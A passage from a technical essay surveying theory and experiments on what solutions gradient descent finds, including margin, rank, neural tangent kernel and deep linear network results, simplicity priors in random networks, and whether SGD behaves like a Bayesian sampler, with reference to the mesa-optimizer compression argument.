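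Testing the forecast also requires a way to recognize search, which outputs alone cannot provide. In the maze, a researcher could check whether the hidden activity encodes each square's distance from the exit, and whether altering that distance changes the chosen move. For more realistic tasks, it is less clear what to look for. *Searching for Search* points out that there are many more kinds of search algorithm than the usual examples suggest, and that researchers lack a clear idea of what "search" covers. Some defenders of the compression argument now use the word for any procedure that can take in a wide range of goals and return a plan, even if it relies mostly on heuristics and stored solutions to common subproblems. People plan a trip to the shops this way when they settle on a free hour and a nearby shop without comparing complete plans. This broader meaning addresses the objection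 that search is inefficient, but makes search much harder to distinguish from the bundle of heuristics that critics expect. A usable test might be whether the same internal machinery produces a suitable plan when an experimenter replaces one goal with another.

The work on graph connectivity shows that forecasts about a network's algorithm can be very specific. Ye and colleagues use the number of layers and the mix of training graphs to predict whether a network will learn to join up paths or to count links. They remark that a rougher estimate of the 3^L limit would not have given such clear predictions. They base their forecast on an analysis of the architecture and its gradients, with no premises about description length.

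## What theorems say about the solutions gradient descent finds

In some settings, one can derive from gradient descent's update rule which solution training will reach, even though the rule contains no term for simplicity. Ye and colleagues did this for a simplified transformer on graph connectivity. Most theorems of this kind concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size approaches zero. Several show that training favors solutions that are simple by a specific measure, such as margin, rank or frequency. The theorems differ greatly in how much of the network's internal structure they determine.

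### The widest margin

A linear classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is its list of weights. If one choice of w separates two classes of training examples, infinitely many others do too. The usual loss for an example with label y = ±1 is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Lengthening a separating w always lowers this loss, so w grows for as long as training continues. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of w nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example.

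The reason is that once w classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example's pull on w is roughly proportional to e^(−y w·x). Examples close to the boundary therefore come to dominate the gradient. Suppose there are two examples, for which y times x is (2, 0) and (0, 1), and replace the logistic loss by e^(−y w·x), which it approaches when the margins are large. Starting from zero, gradient flow gives

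w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t).

At first w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂ because its example is larger. In the long run w₂ approaches twice w₁. The limiting direction, (1, 2), puts both examples at the same distance from the boundary, and any other direction would put at least one of them closer. The ratio of w₂ to w₁ rises very slowly, from 1.54 at time 100 to 1.82 at time one million, so a real training run may stop well short of the limit.

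The maximum-margin separator is also the shortest vector w for which y w·x is at least 1 on every example. Training on the logistic loss therefore favours a small norm relative to the margin, even without a penalty on the weights. For a linear classifier, this predicts the weights themselves, up to their overall scale.

Lyu and Li extended the result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without added constants are an example. The conclusion is weaker because the limit only has to satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which quite different networks may satisfy. Margin arguments have still led to detailed predictions in special cases such as modular addition, which a later section describes.

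Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, compare the maximum-margin result with neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues observed in 2020. Late in a classifier's training, the activities in the last hidden layer cluster tightly around one mean for each class, and these means form a regular simplex, in which all are equally far apart. With three classes, they form an equilateral triangle. Theorists have since derived this arrangement from the standard classification loss and a little weight decay. The derivation predicts the geometry of the last layer's representations, but that geometry is the same whether the classes are cats, dogs and trucks or three kinds of tumour, so it does not explain how the earlier layers distinguish the classes.

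### Low rank without a small norm

Matrix factorization is a simple setting in which many solutions fit the data. Given a few entries of a matrix, gradient descent fills in the rest by adjusting two or more matrices whose product has to match the known entries. When the weights start small, the completed matrix tends to have low rank, meaning that few of its rows or columns are independent. To explain this, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that, in the limit of tiny starting weights and tiny steps, training a product of two matrices finds the completion with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes).

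Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that neither this norm nor any other can explain the tendency in general. Their example is a two-by-two matrix with three known entries. The top row is (x, 1) and the bottom row is (1, 0), with x unknown. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every norm grows without limit as x does. A preference for a small norm would therefore keep x bounded, and the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0.
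2. The determinant of any exact solution is x·0 − 1·1 = −1. But under gradient flow the determinant of the product never changes sign, provided that the factors start out balanced in size, which is nearly true when all the weights are tiny.
3. Suppose the determinant starts out positive, as it does for half of all random starts. Write d for the network's current estimate of the bottom right entry. As the loss falls, d approaches 0 and the two entries beside it approach 1, so the determinant can stay positive only if x times d stays above about 1.
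4. So x has to exceed about 1/d in size. When d is 0.01, x is at least about 100, and as the loss goes to zero x goes to infinity.

As the missing entry x goes to infinity, so does every norm of the matrix, while the smaller singular value goes to zero and the matrix approaches rank one. Small weights and low rank often go together as descriptions of simplicity, but here they lead to opposite predictions. Someone who expected a small norm would predict that the missing entry is 0, while someone who expected low rank would correctly predict that it grows.

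Gradient descent does not always find low-rank solutions. Simon and colleagues list conditions that strengthen the tendency toward low rank, including small starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on squared weights.

### Very wide networks with frozen features

Training becomes easy to analyse if each hidden layer has an enormous number of neurons, n, and the starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rule for keeping signals at a steady size. Each weight then barely moves in training, but so many small movements add up to a large change in the output. A first-order approximation around the starting parameters θ₀ therefore describes the network throughout training:

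f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The right-hand side is linear in θ, so training reduces to a kind of linear regression. Its course depends on the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

which measures how far a step that changes the output on x also changes the output on x′. With squared error, one can split the network's error into patterns, the eigenfunctions of K, that training removes independently. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). Cutting the error tenfold takes 2.3 units of time for a pattern with λ = 1 and 230 units for one with λ = 0.01.

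According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), which reviews earlier work, the spectrum of the starting kernel determines the inductive bias in this limit, and common architectures have kernels that strongly favour simple functions. Simple functions here are usually those that change slowly with the input. They tend to have large eigenvalues, and training learns them first, which researchers call spectral bias. Parity is among the least simple functions by this measure.

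Given the kernel and the data, theorists can calculate the function that training will produce and estimate its error on new inputs. Of the five grades of prediction, this covers accuracy and the function on new inputs. There are no learned representations to predict, because the hidden features keep their random initial values. The approximation therefore excludes the process by which a network might develop a mechanism.

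Ordinary networks change their features during training, and theorists have proved that on some structured tasks these networks need fewer examples than any kernel method. Simon and colleagues say the frozen-feature theory often overestimates how much data networks need, though they also cite evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to the linear regime. Dividing the output weights by the network's width n, instead of by √n, makes even infinitely wide networks learn features.

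An experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduce, shows that the scale of a network's output can affect whether its weights reveal what it learned. A "student" network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network with three. Multiplying the student's output by 0.1 forced its weights to grow, and they clustered around the teacher's three directions. Multiplying it by 30 let the loss fall while the weights hardly moved. Someone inspecting the weights could see the teacher's structure in the first student, but the second student's weights would still look nearly random. Both students had the same data and architecture, so no one could have predicted this difference from those alone.

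Outside the frozen regime, more general theorems usually describe the solution in less detail. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) makes no structural assumptions about the dataset. It shows that while the weights are small, a simpler function of the data approximates the dynamics, and it connects the features to the highest and lowest points of that function. These results prove a simplicity bias but "do not explicitly characterize the learned features".

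### The deep linear network

Theory can predict all the weights if one removes the nonlinearity instead of freezing the features. The two-layer linear network W₂W₁x can express only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the two matrices are multiplied together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for this training exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

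They assume whitened inputs, which means that someone has rescaled the data so that the input features are uncorrelated and equally variable. All the information that training uses is then in the matrix C, the sum of yxᵀ over the examples, which records how strongly each output feature goes with each input feature. Gradient flow on the squared error gives

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

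where τ is one over the learning rate. Any matrix can be broken into modes by the singular value decomposition:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with a strength s, and different modes are perpendicular. If the inputs are names of living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

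Now give every mode its own direction r in the hidden layer, perpendicular to those of the other modes, and start with

W₁ = Σ p r vᵀ and W₂ = Σ q u rᵀ,

where each sum runs over the modes, and p and q are two small numbers for each mode. Substituting these into the equations of motion makes all the terms that mix different modes vanish. What remains for each mode is

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

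The network's version of the mode has strength a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). The two equations also keep p² − q² constant, so if p and q start equal they remain equal, and p² + q² is then 2a. Hence

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

This is the equation for growth that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling, here s. Its solution from a starting strength a₀ is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

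and the mode reaches half its final strength at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

With a₀ = 0.001, a mode with s = 4 gets there at about 1.04τ and a mode with s = 1 at about 3.45τ. A network with both modes develops like this:

| Time | Learned strength of the mode with s = 4 | Learned strength of the mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1.04τ | 2.0 | 0.008 |
| 1.61τ | 3.96 | 0.024 |
| 3.45τ | 4.00 | 0.50 |
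| 5.75τ | 4.00 | 0.99 |

At 1.61τ the network has learned 99% of the strong mode and about 2% of the weak one. Its input-output matrix is almost exactly rank one, and the loss then plateaus until the network learns the weak mode.

The order comes from the factor a on the right of the growth equation, which makes a mode's growth depend on how much of it the network has already learned. A single matrix lacks that factor, so the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every mode reaches half strength at τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, whatever its strength. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) makes the same comparison and finds that learning time in a shallow network depends only weakly on a mode's strength. The one-layer and two-layer networks can compute the same functions and end up with the same one, so the staged learning comes from how the parameters combine.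 With D matrices in a chain, the equation becomes τ da/dt = D a^(2−2/D)(s − a), which includes both cases.

Since p and q both equal √a, the solution predicts the weights at every moment except for the hidden directions r, which come from the starting weights. A forecaster can therefore predict how similar the hidden activity will be for any two inputs, but not which neuron will respond to animals. This agrees with what Braun and colleagues found for perfect solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights.

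Saxe and colleagues checked the formula on 32 items whose 1,000 features followed a five-level family tree. It closely matched linear networks that started from small random weights instead of the special starting point. It also approximated a network with a mildly nonlinear activation, tanh, reasonably well, though they warn that this agreement probably depends on the task. Such a network is almost linear while its weights are small, so the formula should lose accuracy as they grow.

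This is a simplicity bias in the sense of rank: the network passes through approximate solutions of rank one, two, three and so on, learning modes in order of how much of the data each explains. Strictly speaking, the bias concerns when the network learns each mode. With whitened inputs, only one linear function fits best, and a network with enough hidden neurons eventually reaches it. The order of learning affects the final result if training stops early, which leaves out weak modes that may only be noise, or if more than one solution fits the data, as in matrix completion. Rank also differs from description length. The network learns a strong mode with random patterns u and v before a weak mode with a neat pattern, even though the random patterns take many bits to describe.

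### From saddle to saddle

Loss curves with plateaus and sudden drops are also common in nonlinear networks. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer a general explanation in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They consider layers that add up the contributions of interchangeable units. These units can be neurons, the sliding filters of a convolutional network, or the attention heads that a transformer uses to move information between positions in its input. A solution counts as simple if the architecture can express it with few units. In a linear network this means low rank, and in a ReLU network it means few kinks in the function.

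Their explanation uses saddles, points where the loss is flat to first order but still falls away in some directions, as at a mountain pass. Gradient flow slows down near a saddle, which produces a plateau. The account has three parts:

1. Wide networks contain the resting points of narrow ones. Take a network with one unit that training can no longer improve. Add a second unit that is a copy of the first and divide the output weight between them, or, in many architectures, add a unit with zero weights. The function is unchanged and the gradient is still zero, but in general the wider network can now improve, so the point is usually a saddle.
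2. A wide network that behaves like a narrow one goes on doing so. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, and therefore stay identical under gradient flow. Such a set of parameter settings, which training cannot leave once it is exactly inside, is an invariant manifold.
3. From small starting weights, training tends to leave each saddle close to an invariant manifold with only one or a few more effective units, and follows it to the next saddle.

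The third part depends on a reason for one unit's worth of structure to grow before the rest, and Zhang and colleagues find two. If a unit's contribution is linear in its incoming weights, as in the deep linear network, the strongest correlations in the data grow fastest in all units at once. If the contribution is quadratic in those weights, as in a simplified attention layer, the unit with the largest starting value outgrows the others. They illustrate the second case with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the larger reaches 1 at time 99, when the other is still at 0.083.

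The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding units shortens the plateaus of linear attention, because the largest starting values then lie closer together, but has little effect on a linear network. Making all the correlations in the data equally strong removes the later plateaus of a linear network but only shortens those of linear attention. They also correctly predicted that a linear network with large, low-rank starting weights would still learn in stages, but without an initial plateau. These tests are good evidence for these mechanisms in the models they studied.

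The results on saddles and invariant manifolds cover deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. Tanh networks probably do not follow the pattern in general, since weights of rank one do not keep such a network on an invariant manifold. Large random starting weights also tend to prevent the pattern. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction for escaping the saddle at zero, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as large as any other, which guarantees a factor of only two at layer 16.

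Counting units is close to Carlsmith's preferred count of effective parameters. It can be used to predict how many units a network will use at each stage, but not what each newly used unit will compute. Predicting that requires solving the dynamics with the actual data, as in the linear network.

All of these results rely on gradient flow, which limits them. In the experiments of Das and colleagues, the starting weights kept their effects under SGD with a low learning rate, the training that most closely resembled gradient flow. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each parameter, the spread in accuracy fell from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3 under the same schedule. A theorem that traces the final network back to its starting weights may therefore not apply to a training method that largely erases their influence.

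### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general mathematical theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. It would start from first principles and make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. They point out that researchers know a neural network's architecture, data and update rule and can record every weight and activation, so the obstacle to such a theory is complexity.

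The evidence comes from five lines of research. These include solvable models, such as the deep linear network; limits, such as infinite width; and the study of hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training. Engineers who scale these settings correctly with width can find a good learning rate on a small transformer and reuse it on a much wider one.

A fourth line of work consists of simple empirical laws. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data falls as a power law in computing power, data and network size. In training on the full dataset with learning rate η, the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction, rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value. In a bowl with curvature h, each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more once h exceeds 2/η.

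The fifth line is universality. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and networks with different starting weights, or even trained on different kinds of data, often develop similar representations. If this holds widely, path dependence is lower than one might fear, which would make mechanisms easier to predict. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it, and they leave open in what sense differently trained models converge.

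Most of these regularities concern aggregate statistics, such as an average loss, a largest curvature or the overall geometry of a layer. Simon and colleagues consider this the right level for a theory, and compare it to the way physicists describe a gas without following each molecule. Even at this level, the theory has large gaps. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the dataset and the architecture, so engineers measure it on small models and extrapolate, which forecasts overall performance well but doesn't explain it.

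They expect learning mechanics to help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. Interpretability researchers commonly assume that meaningful features correspond to directions in a layer's activity, that mechanisms are located in identifiable parts of the network, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. It could also explain why mechanisms form, whereas interpretability has mostly described them after they have formed. Interpretability also gives theorists concrete phenomena to explain.

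Simon and colleagues do not expect this kind of mathematics to answer questions about meaning by itself, because it is "too low-level". Nobody can write a formula that tells cats from dogs from the pixels of a photograph, and a theory stated in terms of curvature and singular values does not include concepts like "cat". They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. On this view, the psychological properties, which matter most in arguments about AI risk, are the furthest from what the theorems describe.

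Simon and colleagues also answer several objections to seeking a theory of deep learning. To the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that major sciences usually take decades to develop, and that deep learning's practical success is recent and has brought many new phenomena and many more researchers. They concede that a full theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that partial theories already help, for example in choosing learning rates. Some critics expect AI systems to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and add that people need a theory they can understand to oversee AI. The point about oversight is stronger than the forecast, for which they offer little evidence.

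Another objection is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning, and they answer that it needs both. If they are right, it will be hard to predict mechanisms from an inductive bias alone. In the deep linear network, the equations of training explain why the network learns strong modes first, but the data determine what the modes are. No comparable description exists for natural language or photographs, although theorists have identified some regularities, such as the power law that word frequencies follow.

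Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep learning minimizes any general notion of complexity. They note that researchers have characterized the supposed bias precisely only in very specific settings, and they leave open whether the right measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the norm of the weights or something else. The compression argument for mesa-optimizers depends on the answer, because one of its premises is that training favours short descriptions. The theorems so far establish preferences for wide margins, low rank, slowly varying functions and few units, each under its own conditions, but none establishes a preference for short programs.

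## Measuring which functions random networks compute

Most of the evidence for a preference for short descriptions comes from untrained networks. Researchers estimate the prior over functions, P(f), by sampling millions of random parameter settings. Functions with short descriptions appear far more often than they would if functions were drawn uniformly. Whether this matters for trained networks depends on how closely SGD resembles sampling solutions at random.

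### The coding-theorem bound

In 2018 Dingle, Camargo and Louis gave a general reason to expect this pattern, and Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied it to neural networks in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Take any map from inputs to outputs and draw the inputs at random. For a neural network, the random input is a complete setting of the parameters and the output is the function f that the network computes. Under certain conditions,

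P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reasoning behind the bound is roughly as follows:

1. If a short program can carry out the map, another short program can run it on every parameter setting (rounded to some fixed precision) and count how often each function occurs. That program therefore has access to all the probabilities.
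2. Given the probabilities, one can assign code words as in Morse code, with short ones for frequent functions. A function with probability P(f) gets a code word of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits.
3. The program and the code word together describe f, so K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of the program.
4. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1, and b stands for the length of the program. In practice researchers have to replace K with something they can compute, which changes both constants.

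Valle-Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for the map. It must be simple compared with a typical output, and it must be nonlinear. It must have many more inputs than outputs, so that outputs can differ in probability, but the number of outputs must still be large. It must also not produce mainly pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, because these have short programs but score as complex on any practical measure.

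They argue that neural networks meet the first condition because the description of a network's layout grows only logarithmically with the number of binary inputs n, whereas a typical function of n bits takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. This argument works for large n. But many of the experiments use seven inputs, for which a typical function takes only 128 bits, and a program that builds and evaluates a network would be longer than that in any ordinary language. At that size, the argument makes the pattern plausible but doesn't establish it, so the pattern has to be measured.

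The bound also sets only an upper limit on probability. A very probable function must have a short description, but a function with a short description can have any probability below its limit, including zero. The bound does not imply that a map is biased, since it would still hold if every function were equally improbable. However, a further statistical argument shows that the outputs found by random sampling usually have probabilities near the limit on a logarithmic scale. The unknown constants weaken the bound further. If the descriptions of two functions differ in length by ten bits, their limits differ by a factor of 1,024 when a is 1 but only 32 when a is ½, and neither figure is the ratio of their actual probabilities.

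### A perceptron with seven inputs

One can work out some of these probabilities by hand for a perceptron, the simplest kind of network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has seven binary inputs and no bias term (a constant that many networks add to the sum, unrelated to inductive bias). If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, all seven are negative with probability (½)⁷ = 1/128. The sum can then never be positive, so the perceptron outputs 0 on all 128 inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ functions from seven bits to one, so a uniform draw over functions would give the constant-zero function about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ draws.

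Other functions with short descriptions fare very differently. These are the probabilities when each weight is uniform between −1 and 1:

| Function | What the weights must satisfy | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | all seven are negative | 1/128 |
| 1 if any input is 1 | all seven are positive | 1/128 |
| Copy of the first input | the first is positive and outweighs the other six together, which are all negative | 1/645,120 |
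| Parity | no weights work | 0 |

Parity is impossible because an input with a single 1 must give the output 1, so every weight must be positive, but an input with two 1s must give 0, so some pair of weights must sum to zero or less. None of the four functions' probabilities exceeds the ceiling, but they depend on how the signs and sizes of the weights combine in a sum, and description length alone would not have predicted them.

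### Sampling larger networks

Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. This network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible Boolean functions of those inputs. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared.

They used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a file-compression method, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. It treats a function as the string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in numerical order, and cuts the string into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The complexity is the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards, multiplied by log₂ 128, which is 7. The two constant functions have a complexity of 7 by definition. Copying the last input gives 010101…,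 which splits into 0, 1 and one long repetition, so its complexity is 21. Copying the first input also scores 21 and "1 if any input is 1" scores 17.5, although the perceptron computes the latter function 5,040 times as often as it copies the first input.

In the larger network, every function with a high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the distribution of the random parameters had little effect. The probability of the function in rank r, counting from the most common, closely followed Zipf's law,

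P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (88.7 r),

which has no adjustable constants. The most common function should therefore appear in about 1.1% of draws. Over all 2¹²⁸ ranks the law covers about 39 powers of ten, a figure that Valle-Pérez and colleagues give as an estimate. Ten billion draws cannot reveal probabilities much below one in ten billion, so most of that range is extrapolation. If the law does hold all the way down, half of the total probability belongs to the 2⁶⁴ most common functions, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A random network is then vastly more likely than a uniform draw to compute any particular simple function, but it will still usually compute a rare one.

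The prior can also yield a guarantee about accuracy, on the assumption that training picks more or less evenly from the parameter settings that fit the data. Let P(S) be the probability that a random network labels all m training examples correctly, and ε its expected error on new examples. Then, with confidence 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The more likely a random network is to fit the training data by chance, the lower the upper bound on its error. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images, the bound was 13.4% for handwritten digits (actual error 2.3%) and 48.5% for small photographs (actual error 32.0%). The bounds are loose but rank the two tasks correctly. The bound for digits implies that a random network has a chance of roughly one in 10⁶²⁰ of fitting all 10,000 labels. This is too small for random sampling to be a practical training method, but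 far larger than the chance of matching the labels with coin tosses, which is one in 10³⁰¹⁰.

### Networks with a weaker preference

All these networks prefer simple functions, so studying them cannot show that this preference causes trained networks to generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by varying the strength of the preference. They used ten-layer networks with tanh activations. As the spread σ of the random weights grows, these networks enter a chaotic regime, in which similar inputs produce very different outputs, and their preference for simple functions weakens. Changing σ hardly affects ReLU networks.

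They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 seven-bit inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple target functions, networks with σ = 8 did much worse than those with σ = 1, and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among the functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

Networks with σ = 8 are still strongly biased towards simple functions. The researchers estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable in them as the average function. This bias is too weak to make random networks usually compute simple functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. If P(f) falls as 2^(−0.9K) instead,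 a given function of complexity 0 is still 2⁹⁰ times as probable as a given function of complexity 100. But there are roughly 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions at level 100, so a random network is about 2¹⁰, or roughly a thousand, times as likely to compute a function at that level as one at level 0. Sampling confirmed that the distribution over levels is nearly flat at σ = 1 and heavily tilted towards complex functions at σ = 8.

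Mingard and colleagues used these measurements to predict how complex the learned functions would be. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For a function that is wrong on 5% of inputs, the probability of fitting 64 examples is about 4%. At each level of complexity, they calculated this probability for the few functions with the lowest error and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result matched the spread of complexities across 1,000 training runs well, for different targets and training-set sizes. The calculation requires the target function, which a forecaster would not normally know, and it predicts the complexity of the learned function rather than the function itself.

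Similar networks trained on small sets of digits and photographs also generalized worse as σ or the number of layers increased, though the researchers could not calculate the predictions for these datasets. They also could not make the bias toward simplicity much stronger than it is in ordinary networks, and they warn that simplicity is only one of many inductive biases.

The preference thus depends on the network's design. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that adding layers beyond the second hidden layer shifts the prior towards simpler functions, whereas depth has the opposite effect in chaotic tanh networks. *Neural Redshift* draws a more general conclusion from its measurements of random networks. As Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarize it in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, most of parameter space corresponds to functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low.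 On this account, each architecture is biased towards its own level of complexity, and "simplicity bias" describes the common case in which that level is low. A forecaster would have to measure the level for each architecture.

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the closest comparison between actual training and drawing random parameters until a network fits the data. It estimates two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f|S) is the probability that SGD from a random start arrives at f. P_B(f|S) is the probability that a random network computes f, given that it fits S. P_B is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by removing from the prior every function that contradicts the data and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add to one.

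In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. The researchers counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training set. They trained a million networks, stopping each as soon as it classified every training image correctly. For the posterior, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly matches random networks when the layers are infinitely wide.

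The two distributions were close. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both, and each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The agreement held to varying degrees for other optimizers, for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, and for a recurrent network on film reviews. In the convolutional case, adding a layer that keeps only the strongest signal in each small patch of the image made the best function found more probable under both the posterior and training. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior supplies most of the inductive bias and that SGD's contribution is second-order.

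The agreement is somewhat less informative than the number 10³⁰ makes it seem. Errors on different test images turned out to be nearly independent, so multiplying the probabilities for each image gives an estimate of the probability of a whole set of answers. Much of the match between the two distributions could then come from the same few images being hard in both. The comparison also covers only functions that turn up in sampling. For functions with many errors, the claim that SGD shares the posterior's exponential preference is a conjecture.

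Theory does not guarantee that SGD samples from the correct Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) argues that SGD would in effect sample from a posterior if its gradient noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point, and that this posterior would be correct only at one particular noise level. Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that agreement also depended on how widely the posterior's random weights were spread. Plain SGD failed to fit the training set in their seven-input network, so they used two variants, which agreed well with the posterior when the spread was wide and much less well when it was narrower.

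### Guess-and-check and the volume hypothesis

Gaussian processes describe infinitely wide networks, so researchers have also tried to compare SGD with random sampling of parameters in finite ones. The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume in parameter space than those that do not. SGD would then find a solution that generalizes well simply because most solutions do.

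The most direct test, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network fits the training set, then measures that network's accuracy on new examples. Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that typical networks that fit the data generalize if a narrow "teacher" network could have produced the labels. To see why, suppose that fixing k bits of a wide network's weights makes it reproduce the teacher. Each guess then succeeds with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the procedure tries at most about 2ᵏ functions before it stops. A function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs fits m examples with probability 0.9ᵐ. Once m exceeds about 6.6k, such a function is unlikely to fit all the examples even in 2ᵏ attempts. For k = 100, that means about 660 examples. The width of the guessed network matters only if it changes k. Simplicity here means the teacher's small size, which is closer to a count of effective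 parameters than to the length of a program.

Experiments gave conflicting answers. Peleg and Hein (2024) found that guess-and-check generalizes worse than SGD, but it takes so much computation that they could test it only on tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples. Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular simulation and much more data, and found that typical solutions in many cases generalize as well as SGD's or better. Pakman and colleagues set out to reconcile these results, suspecting that the size of the training set explained the difference.

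They studied networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Finding a network that fits hundreds of labels by random guessing is infeasible, so they used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm moves through the space of networks by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how common each combination is, raises that estimate at every visit, and tends to reject moves towards combinations already estimated to be common. This leads it to rare combinations that ordinary sampling would never reach. Once it has visited all the combinations about equally often, it continues with smaller adjustments until the estimates settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

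For the smallest of their three architectures, the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training set compares with gradient descent on the full training set as follows:

| Images | Training size | Random networks | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
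| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

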